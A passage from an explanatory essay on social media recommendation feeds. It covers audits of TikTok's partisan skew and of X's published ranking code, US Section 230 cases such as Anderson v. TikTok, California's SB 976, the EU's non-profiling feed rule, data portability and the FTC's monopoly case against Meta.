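Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that suited their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Attacks on the Democrats made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, whereas attacks on the Republicans made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. Praise for the other party was rare in both groups, at 2% to 3%. The 11.5% and 7.5% figures are probably percentage points, because the relative difference in attacks was far larger.

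The comparison assumes that an even-handed system would treat the two kinds of account symmetrically, which is true only if the two parties' supporters make similar numbers of equally watchable videos. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* matched its starting channels by followers and likes, but explains that the Republican channels were more often independent creators and the Democratic ones more often officeholders. It may be easier to keep finding videos for someone who has been watching independent creators than for someone who has been watching members of Congress.

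Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain the skew towards Republicans, using 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on public figures such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The actual skew was substantially larger than the models predicted, so popularity alone is an unlikely explanation. But the public figures don't include how long people watched, which is among TikTok's most important signals. If viewers of every persuasion tended to watch videos attacking Democrats to the end, a system with no political purpose could produce the same skew. The researchers calculated how strong a hidden signal of this kind would have to be to explain the gap, and they say they can't tell whether the cause was TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

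The audit is strong evidence that new accounts with opposite politics got different treatment in 2024. Its findings are also consistent with a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side. The audit is weaker evidence about people who have used TikTok for years, because no account in the study was more than a week old.

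### How much outsiders can find out

That audit took a lot of work, even though it compared only two kinds of invented user. The team attempted 567 runs and discarded 244, often because a phone lost its connection or TikTok identified the account as a bot. They wiped every phone after each week. In November 2024 TikTok tightened its bot detection, which ended the study, although the researchers had hoped to examine the period after the election.

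Results from such audits also go out of date. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), a team spent about nine person-months repeating earlier sock-puppet studies and found significant changes after three years. Watching a video now influenced the feed more than any other action. The team then requested the accounts' records under European data protection law. The records suggested that TikTok may have ignored the accounts' likes and follows in some tests. When an auditor's like doesn't change the feed, the result may therefore only show how TikTok treats suspicious accounts.

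Automation could make repeat audits cheaper. Le (2025) describes a program that learns which actions will drive a feed towards a chosen topic, designed to help regulators look for harmful content. Donated data avoids the problem of unrealistic accounts, but the donors are self-selected and researchers can't control what they do. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) combines both methods and reports that the degree of personalisation varied between users, which is a reason not to treat any single sock puppet as typical.

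Researchers can also request data from the platforms. TikTok lets approved academics download data through an official channel, but Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data Hindered by Bias*, conclude that the channel needs changes to make the data more representative and accurate. When the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, one of the three failings it listed concerned researchers' access to data.

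Meta publishes lists of the 20 most-viewed posts, Pages, links and domains on Facebook in the United States. According to its companion guide, Meta credits views of a reshared post to the original post, so the lists can't show how much of a post's audience came through friends and how much through recommendation. The guide describes ranking only in general terms and without numbers, for instance that a post from a friend gets a higher relevance score.

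### Following X's code upstream

Published code ought to show how a system works as well as what it produces, but few people have tried to audit a feed this way. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one audit examined source code directly, and it was not of a recommender system.

Their own audit, from November 2026, covers the September 2025 version of the repository that Twitter first published in 2023, not the rewritten system that X released in January 2026. They had started the audit before the rewrite came out, and X's help pages still pointed to the older code.

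The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer started with the finished For You feed and worked backwards. They listed the components that X described as active or new, found where the feed called each one, and confirmed that the current system could reach that code. They then traced every piece of information back to its origin, or as far as the published files allowed, and sorted each component into one of four classes.

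| Class | What an outsider can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are removed before scoring |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The discount for strangers' posts, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III. Interface only | That the code asks another service for a result | Spam and quality labels from X's language model, Grok |
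| IV. Opaque | Only that something with this name exists | The list of "evergreen" content chosen for extra routes into feeds |

A single post can pass through all four. For example, the system might consider showing a viewer a reply from someone with a paid checkmark whom the viewer doesn't follow. Outsiders can read the 48-hour rule. A model not included in the release then predicts 15 reactions to the reply, and the code adds them up using weights that X sets elsewhere. Next come two visible discounts, one for strangers and one for replies. If X uses the published values, they leave 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the score. The system may then remove the reply if Grok labels it as spam, but the release doesn't define spam. Finally, the system combines the remaining posts with other material, including a row of videos from a product whose code X did not publish.

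Bekavac and Mayer found 13 of these dead ends, where running code depends on something X withheld. They include the ranking model, Grok's instructions and label definitions, the evergreen list, and the operating values of 30 ranking weights, all of which the published code sets to zero. Ten of the 13 fall into classes III and IV. The researchers conclude from this that the parts that decide which posts to filter and how to rank them are the least open to inspection. This is more accurate for the most influential parts than for all of them, since the 48-hour filter is fully visible and the weights belong to class II.

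In 2023 anyone could read in the code that a paid checkmark raised an author's score. By 2025 the code for those boosts was gone or no longer ran, but the ranking model still took the checkmark as an input. The checkmark might still raise the author's score, or it might lower it or have no effect, and only someone with access to the model could find out.

The code also contains a label for each post's political leaning. According to a comment beside it, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. A related function can record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received. This function is off by default, the published files don't show whether X has turned it on, and nobody tells users that such a record may exist.

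Published code can also mislead readers when it includes old versions. The repository still contained three older versions of the feed, which referred to 36 settings that no longer existed. These would have looked like 36 more undisclosed settings if the researchers had not checked whether the current feed could reach them.

The 13 dead ends may not all apply to today's X. Phoenix does the scoring in the 2026 system, but in the 2025 code it was an alternative model, switched off by default. X has also published ranking weights since then, which Bekavac and Mayer ask for. They also ask for Grok's instructions, the settings X actually uses, and releases that keep pace with the live system. Outsiders still can't confirm that the code they read is the code X runs.

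More disclosure may not help much where language models label posts. An auditor who runs a post through Grok again may get a different label from the one X stored and used, whereas a fixed formula gives the same answer each time. The auditor would need the stored labels as well as the model.

### What friend-based feeds kept secret

Friend-based feeds also had secret weights. Facebook described its early formula at a conference, but it did not show users their affinity scores for their friends or tell them when a low score had dropped a friend from their feed. Facebook's old feed was mostly not chronological, although people who remember it as transparent are probably thinking of a chronological feed.

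Even so, Ben knew a good deal without seeing the ranking weights. He knew that the posts in his feed came from people he had chosen or had been passed on by them, and he could see who had shared a video. If he suspected that he was missing Ana's news, he could compare her profile with what his feed had shown him. This didn't tell him why a post had been left out, but it let him notice that it was missing. On TikTok, the posts he misses are everything else on the platform, which is too much to check this way.

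Follow lists also let outside researchers compare a person's ranked feed with the tweets from accounts that person followed, whatever weights the ranking used. Bouchaud and colleagues were able to map part of the network, covering six million accounts and 303 million follow ties.

Public follow lists also made users less private. Researchers have estimated Twitter users' politics from whom they retweeted, and an employer could do something similar by reading an employee's public follow list. A profile inferred by the platform may reveal far more about the employee, but the employer can't look it up.

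## Who answers in law for what a feed shows

Suppose a platform shows a ten-year-old girl a stranger's video of a dangerous stunt, and she hurts herself copying it. The video's creator may be liable, but he may also be anonymous, penniless or abroad, so her parents would rather sue the platform. In the United States, their chances depend largely on whether a court thinks the platform only passed on someone else's video or that choosing it for her was the platform's own act.

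### Section 230 and the For You page

Platforms' main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it after a state court held that the operator of an online message board could be liable for users' defamatory posts.

Because the protection extends to users, it generally covers people who reshare posts. If Carl reshares a stranger's libel, the victim can sue the stranger but probably not Carl or Facebook. Carl's friends could still think less of him for sharing it.

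Before 2024, federal appeals courts tended to treat ranking as part of publishing. In 2019, for example, the Second Circuit held that Facebook did not become the creator of other people's posts by arranging them with an algorithm, even if users had not looked for those posts.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, departed from this view in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (Shwartz, 2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended the video on her For You page. A lower court relied on Section 230 to dismiss her mother's suit, but the Third Circuit revived it.

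Shwartz started from the wording of Section 230, which protects a platform only from claims about information provided by others. Eight weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that when a platform compiles other people's posts according to its own editorial judgement, it produces its own expression, which the First Amendment protects. Shwartz concluded that if a curated feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own under Section 230, so the section does not protect the platform from claims about it.

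In a footnote, she limited this to videos that TikTok chose. If Nylah had found the video by searching, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content. The opinion doesn't cover the case in between, where the child follows the account but the ranking has moved its video to the top.

Judge Matey agreed with part of the result but did not rely on *Moody*. He would have protected TikTok from liability for hosting the videos, but not for knowingly distributing and recommending them. According to the complaint, TikTok already knew that several children had died. The judges had to assume at this stage that the complaint was true, so they decided only that the case could continue.

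The reasoning has drawn criticism. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) objects that the majority in *Moody* never used the phrase "first-party speech" and was discussing the compilation of third-party speech. That objection seems sound, because the poems in an anthology are still the poets' work, even though the editor expresses something by choosing them. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, from the privacy group EPIC, also criticizes the reasoning but defends the result on the simpler ground that the family was suing over TikTok's own conduct in designing the system.

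### Courts that treat ranking as editing

The Fourth Circuit took the older view in 2025. The daughter of a pastor murdered in a church in Charleston, South Carolina, had sued Meta, arguing that Facebook's recommendations radicalised the killer. The majority compared Meta with newspaper editors, who are still publishers even though they choose front-page stories partly to hold readers' attention (quoted by the legal scholar Goldman in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the daughter's appeal that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). The refusal sets no precedent, so the appeals courts still disagree.

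New York's courts dealt with a similar claim after a gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. Survivors and relatives of the victims argued that social media companies had built addictive platforms that pushed extreme content at him. In July 2025, the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed an order that had let the suits proceed, in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The law firm Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) explains that the majority held that recommending posts is both publishing, which Section 230 shields, and an editorial decision, which the First Amendment protects.

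The state's highest court upheld the dismissal on 23 November 2026 by four votes to three, but on different grounds for Meta, Google and Reddit. Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that the majority held the massacre was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how these companies designed their platforms. The court therefore did not decide whether Section 230 protects their recommendations. It upheld the dismissal of claims against Discord, Twitch and some others because the complaints never specified what was addictive about those services.

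Judge Halligan appears to have cast the deciding vote. Goldman (2026) speculates in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that she changed sides, which would explain why the unsigned majority opinion is only six paragraphs long. She agreed with the dissenters that the complaints properly alleged addictive design. But the gunman had researched and planned the attack at length, and she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. A footnote limits the ruling to cases where the platform allegedly harmed the attacker rather than the people suing.

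Ben's niece would have a stronger case than the Buffalo families, because nobody else's decision came between the video and her injury. Even so, her parents would probably lose in the Fourth Circuit if they sued over the recommendation itself.

### Verdicts about design

Other plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over features instead of posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they argued lead to longer and less intentional use.

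The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge denied the companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July. Six million dollars is a small sum for either company, but there are thousands of similar suits, and a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion.

The verdict is weaker evidence about recommendations than about design. A feed of friends' videos could also autoplay, so Kaley's lawyers didn't need to prove that strangers' posts were worse for her than friends'. If the appeals court decides that the harm came from what she watched rather than how the apps delivered it, Section 230 could still defeat her claim.

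Meta has had less success using Section 230 to prevent trials. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, dismissed its early appeal in a suit by state attorneys general over features that allegedly drive excessive use by children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026) adds that the court refused to stop a trial due to begin that week. The reason, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, is that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued. This matters even if Meta eventually wins, because a company usually has to produce internal documents before trial.

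Plaintiffs who were not users have fared worse. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The Supreme Court may still step in, since Meta asked it in August to review a Nevada ruling that let the state pursue claims of addictive design, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

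### California and New York's limits for minors

Lawmakers can also regulate the feed directly, before anyone is harmed. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) requires platforms to get a parent's verified consent before giving a minor an "addictive feed". The Act defines this as any feed that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device, whether or not anyone becomes addicted.

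The exceptions are the main way the law separates what a user asks for from what a platform chooses for her. Judge Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) summarises them. They include posts or creators that the user has "expressly and unambiguously" requested, private messages, and searches that don't draw on the user's history. The next item in a creator's existing series is also exempt if it doesn't start automatically. A teenager can therefore follow a cycling club and see its posts in date order, but the platform needs a parent's consent to show her another club's posts based on what she has viewed.

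The law favours stated preferences over inferred ones, and it favours friends' posts mainly because users add friends by name. Facebook's early formula used a viewer's behaviour to estimate how close they were to each friend, so a feed like that might count as addictive even if every post came from a friend. Carl's reshare of a stranger's video is also doubtful, because the user asked to hear from Carl but not from the stranger.

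Platforms must also let parents limit time on an addictive feed, with a default limit of one hour a day, and switch their child's default feed to one that doesn't use personal information. For now, the consent rule applies only where a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, platforms must follow state rules for assessing age.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, makes a similar distinction. It requires parental consent for under-18s to get personalised feeds, but exempts posts from accounts they chose to follow. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025.

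### A message or a mirror

Meta, TikTok and YouTube argue that SB 976 violates the First Amendment because a personalised feed is their own speech. NetChoice, a trade association that includes Meta and YouTube but not TikTok, had earlier challenged the law's feed rules and lost. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) held for the Ninth Circuit that NetChoice had not shown that enough of the law's applications were unconstitutional. Feeds range from those that convey a platform's own message to those that only reflect users' revealed preferences, and the court thought each company would have to show where its own feed fell in that range.

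The companies then sued separately. Each said, in similar terms, that it was telling users they would find the chosen posts interesting. On 5 August 2026 Davila refused to block the law. He wrote that such a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his example of cat videos, which a platform shows because it predicts the user will watch them, not because its directors think well of cats. Removing posts about self-harm is different, because that involves a moral judgement.

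In *Moody*, the Supreme Court left room for this ruling by expressly declining to decide about algorithms that respond only to what users do online. But the comparison to a mirror is imperfect, because people at X set the ranking weights, and different weights would show Ben different posts from the same history. The companies argued similarly that their employees choose what the system should maximise. Davila was not persuaded, and he may still be right that choosing a weight doesn't amount to telling the user anything.

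The legal scholar Calvert (2026) objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* that the decision also harms minors, who lose an efficient way to find lawful material. This is a real loss, since teenagers can't easily pursue an interest through friends when nobody at their school shares it.

How a court describes the feed has opposite effects on regulation and on lawsuits:

| If ranking is… | Laws limiting the feed | Suits over a recommended post |
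|---|---|---|
| The platform's own speech | Harder for a state to defend | Section 230 may not apply (*Anderson*) |
| A mirror of the user's behaviour | Easier to defend (Davila) | Section 230 more likely to apply, unless the claim is about design |
| Editing of other people's speech | Harder to defend | Section 230 applies (Fourth Circuit) |

TikTok has now lost under both of the first two descriptions. In Pennsylvania its recommendations count as its own speech, so it can be sued over them, while in California they do not, so the state can restrict them. The two judges had different evidence before them. Shwartz relied on allegations that TikTok used children's age and other demographics as well as their behaviour, and TikTok had conceded that the algorithm described in the complaint was like the ones in *Moody*.

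Platforms do best under the third description, which isn't contradictory, although some critics think it is. In a passage that Shwartz quotes, Justice Thomas complained that platforms claim full responsibility for their sites when doing so brings constitutional protection and disclaim it when it could bring liability. But newspapers have First Amendment rights in their choice of articles and can still face libel suits over them. Congress gave online services an additional protection that newspapers lack in print, and Congress could repeal that protection or exclude recommendations from it.

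SB 976's feed rules remain enforceable for now. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila also refused to suspend them during the companies' appeal, finding that compliance would not cause irreparable harm. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California filed its arguments with the Ninth Circuit in October.

### A feed without profiling

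The European Union also gives adults a choice. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that is not based on profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The rule has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023.

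The Act does not require that this version show friends or followed accounts. Facebook and Instagram can offer a chronological feed, but TikTok met the rule by replacing its personalised recommendations with videos popular locally and around the world. That protects users from profiling but does not restore a feed of accounts they chose. If such a feed behaves like the popularity ranking that Morini and colleagues simulated, it will also concentrate attention on very few posts.

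A right of this kind does little for users who can't find the setting or have to select it again every day. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but users had to hunt for them, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling directly and to keep their choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

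The default feed probably matters more than the option to switch, since most participants in the 2023 experiment on X had been using the default. California reverses the default for minors, who get the personalised feed only if a parent agrees.

Most evidence on how these laws affect young people comes from other settings. California's rules are too new for a useful before-and-after comparison. In the 2020 experiment, adults with chronological feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram but more on TikTok and YouTube. A law that covers all the large apps would leave teenagers fewer alternatives to switch to. It might also help those who use an app only because their friends do. Researchers could estimate the effects of California's law by comparing Californians just under 18 with those just over it, before and after platforms start checking ages.

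### Taking a social graph elsewhere

Utah has tried another remedy, making it easier to leave a platform. Its Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025 and effective 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users transfer their data to another service and to let services exchange data through open protocols. The act defines a social graph more broadly than usual, to include a user's posts and reactions as well as their connections to other users.

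If Ben moves to a service with a chronological feed, his follow list is nearly all he needs. The new service can immediately show him posts by the same people, provided they have accounts there or the two services exchange posts. On TikTok, the list would be one signal among many, and most of what made his old feed suit him would be missing.

He couldn't usefully take the inferred profile either, because the numbers in an embedding have meaning only within the model that produced them. On his old platform Ben was at (0.9, 0.2), close to a bicycle repair video at (0.8, 0.1). Another platform's training might put a similar video at (0.1, 0.8) and celebrity gossip at (0.9, 0.1). If that platform copied Ben's numbers, the bicycle video would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.25 and the gossip would score 0.83.

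A record of what he watched, liked and skipped would be more useful, because the new platform could calculate its own profile from it. Regulators interpret the right to portability in European data protection law as covering records of a person's activity but not the conclusions a company has drawn from them. Ben might not miss the record much, however, if the new platform can learn his tastes in an evening. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok detected a new account's interest in cooking within a couple of hundred videos.

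Portability therefore matters most to people who use social media to keep up with particular people. Ben could keep up with Ana after moving, and Ana could keep some of her audience, though a ranked feed might still not show them her posts. Moving a list of friends also moves information about those friends, who may not want the new service to have it.

### Whether friends' posts form a separate market

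In 2020, the FTC tried to use competition law against similar barriers. It sued Meta, accusing the company of refusing to let competing products work with Facebook and of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly. The court dismissed the first claim in 2021 because Meta had dropped those restrictions in 2018, but the claims about the two purchases went to trial.

To show a monopoly, the FTC had to define a market. It proposed "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use mainly to keep up with friends and family, and counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small rival called MeWe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), a market should include whatever consumers treat as a reasonable substitute. One test is whether a company controlling every product in the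 proposed market could profitably make one of them slightly worse. If too many users would leave for something else, that alternative belongs in the market.

In a hypothetical case, Meta can save $1 million by neglecting the features that friends use to share news, and it earns 10 cents in advertising for each hour people spend on its apps. The saving would be a mistake if users responded by moving more than ten million hours to TikTok. Meta would lose the same amount whether they had spent those hours on friends' posts or strangers' videos.

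The court looked at where people's time goes when an app becomes unavailable. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, TikTok and YouTube gained more use than Snapchat. When TikTok went offline for about half a day in January 2025, Facebook and Instagram gained the most. Use of both also rose substantially in India after the government banned TikTok in 2020. In an experiment by one of Meta's expert witnesses, people who were paid to use Facebook or Instagram less moved much of their time to YouTube and TikTok.

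In November 2025 Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta. He accepted that separating social networking from social media might once have made sense, but wrote that "that wall has since broken down" (quoted in Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). The decline in friends' content was central to his reasoning, since Facebook and Instagram now consist largely of the same kind of recommended video as their rivals. With TikTok counted as a competitor, Meta's share of people's time was too small for a monopoly, even without YouTube.

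The FTC has appealed. It argues that TikTok does not meaningfully serve people who want to share with friends and family, according to the summary in *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC's monopoly case fails* (Drecksler, 2026). Meta replied in August, pointing to the small share of friends' posts in both its feeds. The appeals court had not yet set a hearing date.

The evidence supports Meta's position more clearly on how people spend their time than on whether their needs are met. Someone who can't open Facebook for an afternoon may watch TikTok and catch up with her cousins in the evening. The Indian ban lasted much longer, but it shows only that people who lose TikTok turn to Meta's apps. It doesn't show whether people who lose their friends' news would accept TikTok instead. The paid experiment does test a switch in that direction, but it measures hours rather than whether anyone found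 the replacement as good.

Meta found that a cut in friend content barely affected time spent, a result that could be used against either side. If users didn't mind the cut, friends' posts are hardly a separate market. If they did mind but couldn't find those posts elsewhere, Meta could make that part of its service worse without losing users, roughly as a monopolist can. Boasberg favoured the first reading and found it "impossible to believe" that consumers would prefer the apps of a decade ago.

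The appeal faces two further difficulties. Much of the ruling rests on findings of fact, which an appeals court would probably overturn only for clear error. The trial court also held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, so evidence that Meta dominated friend networks when it bought Instagram could not win the case. The FTC did not sue under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which the Congressional Research Service notes lets the government challenge an anticompetitive purchase without proving monopoly power.

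### Carl and the company

When friends passed on most of what a person saw, responsibility was spread over hundreds of people. Most of them had no idea that a video had hurt anyone, and Section 230 protected nearly all of them as well as the platform. When a feed ranks by predicted interest, one company chooses what to show. That company has money to pay damages, records of what it showed to whom, and enough reports from users to notice when a stunt is killing children. Arguing with a friend changes only what that friend shares, but a court order against the company can change what millions of people see.

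In that respect, the platform is easier to sue than it used to be. Shwartz's opinion depends on TikTok having chosen the video, and Matey's depends on what TikTok allegedly knew when it chose it. If Nylah's friends had sent her the video in a private message, her mother would have had a much weaker case against TikTok under either opinion.

It is not yet easy to hold platforms liable, even though they are easier to identify. The families in Charleston and Buffalo lost, and the Los Angeles award is under appeal. Ben's niece's parents would also need to find out why the video reached her. That may require records that TikTok does not have to hand over until a court lets the case proceed. European regulators and California's attorney general can act without proving that a particular video injured a particular child, so they may achieve more than private lawsuits.

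Courts won't help with most of what goes wrong in a feed. If Ben buys a bad mattress or believes a false rumour about a neighbour because of a recommended post, he won't spend thousands of pounds suing, though he might once have complained to Carl for free.
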